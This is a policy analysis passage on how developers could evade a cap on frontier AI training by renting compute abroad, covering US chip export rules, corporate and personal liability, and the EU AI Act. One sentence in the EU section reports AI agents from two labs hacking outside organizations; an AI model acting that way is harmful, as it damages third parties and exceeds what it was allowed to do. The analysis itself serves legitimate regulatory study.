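Smuggling chips is comparable to running a secret cluster at home under a training cap, and renting them to training abroad. Counting smuggled chips with rented ones would exaggerate how much training had moved offshore. Smuggling could even reduce offshore training, because a developer that obtains enough chips in China has less reason to rent them in Malaysia.

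### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore paused approvals for new data centers in 2019 and began accepting applications again in 2022. In 2023 it provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four operators. Its trade ministry told parliament that before the pause, over about five years, it had allowed 14 data centers with a combined 768 MW on state industrial land.

DC Byte counted about 10 MW of data center capacity in Johor in 2021 and well over 1 GW in 2024, although the later figure includes sites still under construction or only planned.

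Without the pause, Singapore would have approved roughly 460 MW in three years at its earlier rate of about 150 MW a year. The DayOne Nusajaya site alone is larger, at 473 MW. Counting all of Johor's growth as leakage would put the leakage rate well over 100 percent, which makes no sense. Most of the growth must have come from demand that hardly existed in 2019, including the AI boom and Chinese companies' need for foreign chips. Land and power were also cheaper in Johor.

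Singapore's pause on new data centers probably started Johor's data center industry, since it forced builders who wanted to serve Singapore to look for land nearby. Singapore had little reason to stop them because it wanted to save its own land and power, not to limit computing elsewhere. In 2025, it agreed with Malaysia to create a joint economic zone with Johor.

Singapore's existing data centers also stayed open, and builders completed projects that the government had already approved. The case is therefore better evidence of where companies build than of where they run their computations.

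### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the only one of these cases in which companies tried to escape their own government. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add records to a shared ledger, and the winner receives new coins. In May and June 2021 the authorities began closing the mines, partly because of financial risk and electricity use.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's mining power from the internet addresses of miners in several large pools. China had about 75 percent in September 2019, and its share was already falling before the ban.

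| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Shares can be misleading here because the total also fell. According to the Cambridge researchers, the ban cut the world's mining power by 38 percent in June 2021, and the total then grew by about 20 percent in July and August. That growth brought it from 62 percent to about 74 percent of its pre-ban level, so roughly a third of the lost power was back within two months. The total returned to its pre-ban level by the end of the year. Some of the recovery came from new machines that had never been in China.

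The zero for August is also doubtful, because China's recorded share jumped to 22 percent in September, too fast for miners to have built new sites. The researchers think that many Chinese miners kept operating at small, scattered sites, sometimes with off-grid electricity, and initially hid behind foreign internet addresses. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing the data service Hashrate Index, that China still had about 14 percent of the world's mining power.

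Miners responded to the ban both by leaving and by hiding. A table of national shares doesn't distinguish machines shipped from Sichuan to Texas from new ones bought in Texas, or show how many machines owners scrapped. Moving abroad didn't always work. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity and cut off power to miners in January 2022.

### What carries over to a training cap

The Chinese AI cases suggest that leakage could be high if the government imposing a restriction still allows developers to rent compute abroad. Chinese developers found operators in several countries willing to rent to them, and some would pay a large premium. Foreign companies bought chips specifically to serve them. The same companies and data centers could serve an American developer, which would be a more attractive customer because renting to it wouldn't put the operator's supply of Nvidia chips at risk unless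 the US government chose to punish the operator.

But Chinese developers broke no Chinese rule merely by training abroad, and they could take the finished model home and sell it openly. If an American developer trained abroad to avoid an American cap, its own government could still act against it. If the law also banned the use of models trained in breach of the cap, the developer might be unable to sell its model at home.

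The United States also tolerated foreign rental for about four years, so the Chinese cases can't show how much training would have moved if Washington had tried to stop the rentals from the beginning. Shortly before the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told cloud companies that it would no longer sell chips to those that rented more than half of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit.

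Bitcoin miners did face a ban from their own government, and a large part of the industry still moved abroad or went underground. This is the strongest evidence that a ban at home doesn't end an activity that remains profitable abroad. But a mining machine is much easier to move than a frontier cluster. One person can carry it, it draws about three kilowatts, and it doesn't need a fast connection to other machines. A miner with a thousand machines can spread them across ten sites in three countries and earn almost as much as before.

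A developer can't scatter a frontier run like that. It also can't hide its chips in a warehouse, because a cluster that draws more than a hundred megawatts needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, as well as cooling equipment that satellites can see. Hidden domestic runs should therefore undermine a cap on frontier training much less than hidden mining undermined China's ban. But if the chips a developer needs are already abroad, it can rent them without shipping anything, and so move faster than a miner could.

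Johor's growth suggests high leakage over several years, since a neighboring country with power, land and customers can build a large industry within five years. This evidence is less relevant to the first year of a cap.

None of these cases gives a leakage rate for frontier training. To calculate one for Chinese developers, we would need to know how much training they would have done at home without the chip restrictions, and how much of their foreign capacity they use for training. They have published neither figure. Indirect measures are also ambiguous. For example, NDTV Profit, citing a JPMorgan analysis, reports that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the export controls began.

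The cases differ in what matters most for a cap, so averaging them wouldn't help. Leakage would probably be high if suitable clusters were available abroad and the developer's government only ordered its own cloud companies to refuse its business. It would probably be low if the developer needed more chips than any foreign cloud could spare, or expected to be punished at home for training abroad.

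## Export rules that follow the chips

A developer could avoid a cap on American cloud companies by renting from a foreign one, but that company would probably use chips designed in the United States. Under its export law, the US can attach conditions to those chips wherever they are. Since November 19, 2026, foreign data centers have needed a license to supply more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese firms, and the US government could adapt that rule to large training runs. The current rule would do little to enforce a training cap because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an American developer could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia without triggering it.

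### How US law stays attached to a chip

A company needs a license from BIS to move certain goods, software or technology. The requirement can apply to an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country, such as a sale between two Malaysian companies. A controlled chip therefore stays under American law no matter how many times it is resold.

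Many of Nvidia's chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which places foreign-made goods under US export law if their makers used US technology. In October 2023, BIS extended the rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). The list now has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A chip also stays under US control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to an analysis in National Law Review (2026).

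Some license requirements, called end-use controls, depend on how the buyer will use an item, whatever its destination. They normally apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a seller can have it even if the buyer never admits to the use.

BIS can also put a company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. American suppliers then generally need a license to sell it certain items, and BIS decides how strictly to review the applications, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Some listings carry a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the license requirement to foreign-made products that depend on US technology. When BIS listed 13 Chinese companies involved in chip development this way, foreign chip factories also needed a license to supply them, according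 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

### Why renting was long not an export

When a Chinese developer rents chips in Johor, it sends data and code to Malaysia and gets results back, but the chips stay there. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the cloud company was not shipping or transmitting any goods, software or technology to its customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. The relevant export was the earlier delivery of the chips to the data center.

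The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a license for advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. But it did not expressly state that chips bought to serve a Chinese tenant were "for" that tenant, according to a separate National Law Review (2026) article on the remote-access rule. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy even one H100 but appeared free to rent thousands.

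Many in Congress thought the same. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, argued that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. He introduced a bill in 2025 to change that.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration broadened the controls in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, among them Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom, that could receive chips without a license. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval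 of license applications until the country reached a cap. Malaysia, Singapore, India and the Gulf states were not among the 18.

Large cloud companies could apply for an approved status that let them build data centers in most of the world without a license for each shipment. In return, an American company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any other single country. The limits counted chips owned by parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid them by setting up a new affiliate. The company also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before transferring chips between countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

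These limits would have slowed a gradual shift of American computing abroad, but they were too loose to stop one frontier run. A company with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the low estimate for Colossus 2 in Memphis, could have put 77,000 of them in Malaysia. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations requires only 32,500 H100s. The limits would have kept a company from placing that many there only if it owned fewer than about 464,000 in total, and a leading cloud provider is unlikely to own so few. The limits also treated a run in Finland like a run in Texas, so a cap would have worked only if Finland had one too.

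The Diffusion Rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A related foreign direct product rule extended this control to weights that a developer had produced abroad. No other American export rule has come so close to regulating the size of a training run, but it controlled only the movement of the finished model, not the training. It would not obviously have stopped an American developer from training in Malaysia and bringing the weights home, because sending something to the United States is neither an export nor a reexport. A developer could also have avoided the control by publishing the weights, though this would be unlikely to make a dangerous model safer.

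BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special approved status for data centers. The approved status is most worth reviving for a training cap, because it gave companies something they wanted in exchange for obeying conditions abroad.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

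The replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027. BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

The central provision requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Aggregate TPP is the sum of this figure across a group of chips. No general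 license exceptions apply, but BIS decides applications case by case, so the provision is not an outright ban.

The threshold counts only the computing power that covered companies can use. A data center with half a million chips is below it if Chinese customers can use 700 H100s, while a far smaller one is above it if they can use 800.

### How much training 12 million TPP allows

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 before rounding. It takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold:

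12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it, as would five racks of GB200s. If a developer ran 758 H100s at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, the largest training run it could complete would be:

758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and one forty-third of 10²⁶. At the same rate, the chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 8-bit numbers they could perform about twice as many operations, but still far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

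The limit is low by other standards too. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, a company could send each customer chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW. At DayOne Nusajaya's ratio of chips to power, 758 H100s would draw only about 0.6 MW. Even Moonshot AI's August rental of 32 servers, the smallest Chinese arrangement described above, would exceed the limit if the servers are outside China and hold eight B300 chips each.

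### What sellers and data centers have to check

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several sites that work as a single pool of resources. The rule adds together the computing power of such "linked data centers". The link can be a digital network, with no dedicated physical connection. This matters less for frontier training than for smaller jobs, because a developer that splits a frontier run across sites needs very fast links anyway.

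Before selling chips, a supplier has to obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau and the D:5 countries, so looking up a tenant's registered address is not enough. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

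If a data center won't or can't explain its screening, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. This presumption would be especially useful for a training cap because it gives a foreign data center a reason to collect information that its own government may not require.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power rented to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese company. A Singapore company could therefore trigger the license requirement by training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The rule might also cover an American developer with Chinese corporate customers, though BIS has given little guidance on how far it extends.

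These obligations continue after delivery, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer. American operators are not exempt, and companies that ship chips must warn the recipient that a later change of use needs permission.

For data centers that already supply a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies, the 90-day deadline for obtaining a license is February 17, 2027. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. WilmerHale notes that the rule also does not specify which prohibition these licenses would lift.

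If the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS, the rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. Social media companies such as TikTok would clearly benefit. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The same chips can often do both kinds of work, so the exemption depends on the customer continuing to use them as the exporter reported.

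### The dispute over the 2023 rule

BIS also claims that some large rentals to Chinese companies have needed a license since 2023. In its view, the phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips that someone exports on a Chinese company's behalf, including when the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center. BIS defines such a user as one that has more than half of the data center's total computing power.

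The old rule and the new one can therefore apply to different sites. Suppose a data center has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese firm. The firm has access to about 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but it uses 60 percent of the site, so the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it, would apply. If a data center with 100,000 H100s rents 10,000 of them to the same firm, the firm has access to about 158 million TPP but uses only 10 percent of the site, so only the new rule would apply.

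This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that computing services were not exports. National Law Review calls the prohibition retroactive and predicts it will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. BIS advises anyone who violated the 2023 requirement to disclose it voluntarily.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce that rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that it did. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS also said the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using their chips if their other activities complied with the regulations. An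 operator could easily have concluded from this that its existing rentals were safe.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill has not passed, but BIS has issued the rule anyway. A court could uphold the parts on chip shipments but reject a license requirement for computing services. If BIS can't require licenses for services to Chinese firms under existing law, it would have an even weaker basis for requiring them for American developers.

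### The five-country license

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the recipient plans to use the chips, and it covers transfers within those countries. When BIS reviews an application, it considers the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

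The exemption for American companies and their foreign subsidiaries applies only if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

Together with older requirements, this leaves the main destinations for offshore computing under different rules.

| Destination | License needed whatever the use? | How BIS treats applications |
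|---|---|---|
| China, other D:5 countries and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some less powerful chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, if it is still on the 2023 list | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for deals involving only certain preapproved companies | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients whose suppliers report monthly | Case by case |
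| Finland and India | No, if they are still off the 2023 list | Not applicable |

Malaysia and the UAE have the sites that could host a frontier training run soonest, and BIS already has some control over new chips going to both countries. BIS could make its licenses conditional on how the chips are later used for training, if it has the authority to do so. But if it attached such conditions only in the listed countries, India and Finland could become more attractive to a developer trying to avoid a cap.

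### Congress and Nvidia's sales limit

Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would give export controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator Dave McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

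Congress may enact something similar by another route. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions, which McCormick supports, against remote access by Chinese AI firms. It would also block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a permanent ban, but Eastland's account is more recent.

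Even if the Remote Access Security Act passed, it might not help enforce a training cap. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as prohibiting foreign entities from obtaining remote access to controlled items without a license. An American developer that rented chips in Malaysia would not be a foreign entity, so Congress would have to extend the law to American customers or write a separate one.

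Nvidia has refused to supply companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. It also warned customers that a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, according to a CNBC report summarized in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

Nvidia's limit resembles BIS's test for a data center's primary user, but it covers the buyer's whole business and counts all its Chinese customers together. Under a percentage limit, a company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese firms. If those were H100s, they could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, far above the new government threshold. Nvidia can refuse a sale without waiting for an investigation, so it could enforce a rule about large training runs faster than BIS could. But it gave up those Chinese-dependent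 customers when legislation and political pressure threatened its business, and it would have less reason to turn away operators that serve American developers.

### What an American developer could still do

Suppose an American developer rents 100,000 chips in Johor and trains a model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the data center belongs to an American cloud company, the new chips don't need a five-country license as long as the supplier reports them. If the data center belongs to a Malaysian company, BIS can examine the purchase but has no published rule against large training runs. After the chips arrive, the rules don't prohibit the developer from using them unless, for example, the developer is training a model for a Chinese company.

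The remote-access rule also doesn't apply to data centers in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese firm may therefore be able to rent computing power in Virginia without triggering the license requirement that would apply in Johor. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This gap would be less serious for a training cap, since a domestic law could regulate American data centers directly.

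### Turning the rule into a training cap

BIS could continue to base a foreign data center's access to American chips on what the center lets customers do, but it would have to change whom the rule covers and what the center counts.

| Part of the rule | Now | Under a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Companies based in Macau or D:5 countries, or with parents there | Everyone, including American developers and data center owners training their own models |
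| Quantity counted | Computing power available at one time | Total operations in a training run |
| Threshold | 12 million TPP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Exempt work | Recommender systems | Answering queries and other work that is not training |
| Existing chips | License needed before a change to a prohibited use | License needed before an unapproved run above the threshold |
| American companies in the five countries | No license if the supplier reports monthly | No license if they also enforce the cap |
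| Information required | Customers and their owners | Also the size of their training runs |

If the TPP threshold were raised, the rule would also have to count chip-hours, because a developer could stay below the new limit by using fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 515 million TPP at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, 43 times the present limit. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, could do the same number of operations in 293 days. Both runs would take about 70 million H100-hours.

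Numerical precision complicates the conversion, because TPP gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, while a limit of 10²⁶ operations counts all operations equally. With 8-bit numbers, a developer could reach the limit in 90 days using about 257 million TPP. BIS could require providers to ask about precision or set the threshold for closer checks low enough to include 8-bit training.

BIS would also need a way to distinguish training from other work. A large data center answering users' queries might supply far more than 515 million TPP to one customer without training anything. BIS could possibly follow the recommender exemption, under which the data center reports what the chips are for and loses the exemption if the use changes. But recommender systems are relatively easy to define, while a language model may answer queries one day and generate training data for its successor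 the next, on the same machines.

Chips already abroad would be the most important to cover, because a developer could use them immediately. BIS's theory that a change of use is a new transfer would let it cover them without recalling any hardware, and starting an unapproved training run could count as the change. Courts may reject this theory, so a clear statute would be better. In writing one, Congress would have to explain why a commercial training run by an American company is a matter for export controls.

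To help with enforcement, BIS could let American companies keep their exemption from the five-country license only if they refuse unapproved runs in all their foreign data centers. The Diffusion Rule offered approved companies a similar bargain, although its conditions concerned security and location. The monthly reports would help BIS find large clusters because they already include each shipment's destination, quantity and TPP, but they would not show what customers later do with the chips.

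### Objections

The present rule would be easier to evade than a cap on frontier training runs. A Chinese firm that wants 2,000 chips can rent them from several unconnected companies, perhaps through different subsidiaries, and a supplier may never discover that the customers are related. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips on one network, though it could still hide behind an intermediary or divide the run into stages at different sites, saving the model after each one. The cap would have to count all the stages as one run, and only the developer might know that they belonged together.

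Enforcement might also come too late. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026. A 90-day run would end long before an investigation like that did. The blacklist could punish the data center afterwards, but the developer would already have its model. To stop a run in progress, BIS would need prompt information from the operator and a quick way to order the operator to suspend service. The November rule does not clearly provide either.

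Congress may improve BIS's knowledge of where chips are. The Chip Security Act, another of the bills cleared for the defense package, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that can track where its processors are for government audits. Location tracking could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show who is using the chips or whether they are training a model.

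The present rule is also expensive to follow. Holland & Knight describes a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would affect far fewer customers, and checking who owns a company that wants to rent 30,000 chips costs little compared with the rental. The larger costs would come from delay, since even a short licensing backlog could leave an expensive site without its chips. BIS could reduce the delay by licensing the data center once and requiring further approval only when a customer plans a very large run.

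Foreign governments may object to American control over what happens inside their data centers. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. A training cap that applied equally to American and Chinese customers would be less discriminatory, but it would extend US control to transactions whose only connection to the United States or China is the chips, such as one between a Malaysian cloud company and a Brazilian developer.

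Stricter conditions would also encourage data center operators to look for chips outside American control. Large AI developers are already becoming less dependent on Nvidia as they turn to their own chips and other suppliers. According to a JPMorgan analysis cited by NDTV Profit, Nvidia's share of their future computing agreements has fallen to 39 percent, compared with more than 80 percent in 2023–2025. But chips from AMD and chips designed by Google are still subject to US export law. Even a chip designed outside the US can be subject to it if a factory uses American technology to make it, and the November rule tightened the requirements for chip designers and foreign factories.

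The realistic alternative is therefore Chinese-made chips, but enough of them would have to be available abroad for a frontier training run. The current rule gives data centers with Chinese customers a reason to buy these chips. A worldwide training cap would give the same reason to data centers that serve frontier developers from any country, though probably not to the many that never host a run near the limit.

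## Rules that follow the developer or the model

An American developer that trained on Chinese chips in a foreign-owned data center could escape both a cap on American clouds and US export law. But it would still be an American company with American engineers, and it would probably want to sell the model in the United States. The government could forbid American companies to exceed the cap anywhere, forbid Americans to help anyone exceed it, or ban US sales of models trained in breach of it. A rule on companies would cover foreign subsidiaries, the most obvious way around the cap. If a developer moved its headquarters and staff abroad, only the sales ban would still have much effect, and it would do little about a model the company never sold.

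### Duties on the whole corporate group

A corporate-group rule makes a parent company answerable for every company it controls. The United States already applies such a rule in its sanctions on Iran. Under the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012, an American parent pays the penalty if its foreign subsidiary does forbidden business with Iran. The act treats a parent as owning or controlling a company if the parent has more than half of the shares by vote or value, holds most of the board seats, or otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or staffing.

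A training cap could use the same test, but it would also have to add up computation across the group. Suppose two subsidiaries rent chips from different clouds and each contributes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to the same model. Neither passes a limit of 10²⁶, but together they have used 1.2 × 10²⁶. The total should also include operations the parent runs on chips rented by an affiliate.

The government would have to prove that the parent controlled the subsidiary and that the training run exceeded the limit. Much of the evidence would be at home, in share registers, board minutes, engineers' messages and the parent's accounts. A company would find it hard to leave $2.2 billion of chip rental out of audited accounts. A court could order the parent to hand over these records and stop the run. It could also collect a fine from the parent's American property without help from the host country.

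The developer could try to avoid the rule by taking a minority stake, such as 40 percent of an Emirati company, with a local fund owning the rest and a contract giving the developer the finished model. A test based only on shares would not cover this arrangement. A broader test would, if the government could show that the developer chose the model's design, the staff and the schedule. But too broad a test would also cover ordinary investors. Amazon owns a minority stake in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, yet few people would say that Amazon trains Anthropic's models.

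A spin-off would go further, because the developer would transfer its code and some of its researchers to a new foreign company owned directly by the developer's shareholders, with no American parent. Moving the whole group's headquarters abroad would have a similar effect.

American companies once used paper moves of this kind to lower their taxes. A 2004 law treats the new foreign parent as an American company for tax purposes if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group does little business in its new country. A training cap could be written with the same test for both spin-offs and changes of headquarters. The test would not stop a developer that took on new investors and moved most of its staff abroad.

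### Duties on citizens and residents

A rule on persons applies no matter who owns the company, so it could cover a minority-owned venture or a spin-off that a rule on corporate groups would miss. US export law already restricts some kinds of help by "US persons", a term that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organized under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

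In October 2022, BIS required US persons to obtain a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involved no American product. The Dutch equipment maker ASML then told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The restriction on US persons did not apply to ASML's Dutch engineers in the Netherlands.

Under a training cap, a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person knew about the unapproved run and helped with it. Login records and messages could show this for engineers who managed the run from San Francisco. A willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government could arrest people who lived in or visited the United States, and could seize property there. If those people stayed abroad, the government would need another country to extradite them, which is unlikely if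 the work was legal there.

The developer could respond by giving the run to foreign engineers outside the United States and keeping its American staff away from it. This would seriously handicap a company whose best researchers worked in California, and even sending code or advice to the foreign team might count as help. A company with a strong research office already in London would manage better.

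Congress would probably have to pass a new law to restrict US persons' work on offshore training runs. The current statute lets BIS control US persons' activities related to weapons of mass destruction, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. An American company's commercial training run fits none of these categories well. A rule on persons would also put employees at risk of prison for their employer's decision, so a fair version would focus on executives and the people in charge of the run.

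### The EU AI Act as a market rule

A market rule applies to whoever sells the model and need not depend on the seller's nationality or the location of the machines. The EU's AI Act is the most developed example, although it sets conditions for selling a model and does not limit the size of a training run.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Providers outside the EU generally need a representative inside it. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives a working definition of such a model as one that was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

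Providers must document how they made the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ threshold poses "systemic risk", so its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. These rules also apply to models trained outside the EU, such as in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

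The Act mentions foreign training most directly on copyright. According to Recital 106, a provider that sells in the EU should have the copyright policy wherever the copying for training took place. Otherwise a company could gain an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage.

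This fits awkwardly with copyright law. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that copyright law mainly judges training by the law of the place where it happens, whereas the AI Act regulates any model made available in the EU. A developer could therefore train a model lawfully in another country and still fail to meet an EU condition of sale. The Act's wording on foreign training is also in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. A market rule meant to enforce a training cap should cover foreign training in a binding article.

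### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including the source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

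The Commission can also interview a company's staff, and it has set up a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Both could help establish the size of a run outside Europe.

The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU had sent more than 30 requests for information by October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI rules, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission can make these requests regardless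 of where the companies trained their models.

But the Act doesn't cap training compute, so the Commission can't use these powers to enforce a cap. A developer may train a model with 10²⁷ operations and sell it in Europe if the developer fulfills its duties under the Act. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If a foreign developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it or keep the model out of the EU, but can't shut down the data center.

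The Commission interprets the Act more broadly than this exclusion suggests. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. A spokesman also said the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects its internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is "product legislation".

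Part of the disagreement depends on whether the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) distinguishes the duties that apply before release, if the Act covers a model, from the question of whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company. A developer planning a European release may have to assess risks during training. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, goes further and commits signatories to continue only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment could stop a training run because of the model's risks, but not because of its size alone.

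### A model that the company never sells

Keeping a model inside the company is probably the best way around a market rule, because the developer could still profit from it. The model could write software, help with research or generate training data for a successor. Even a model meant for sale can first be useful internally. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

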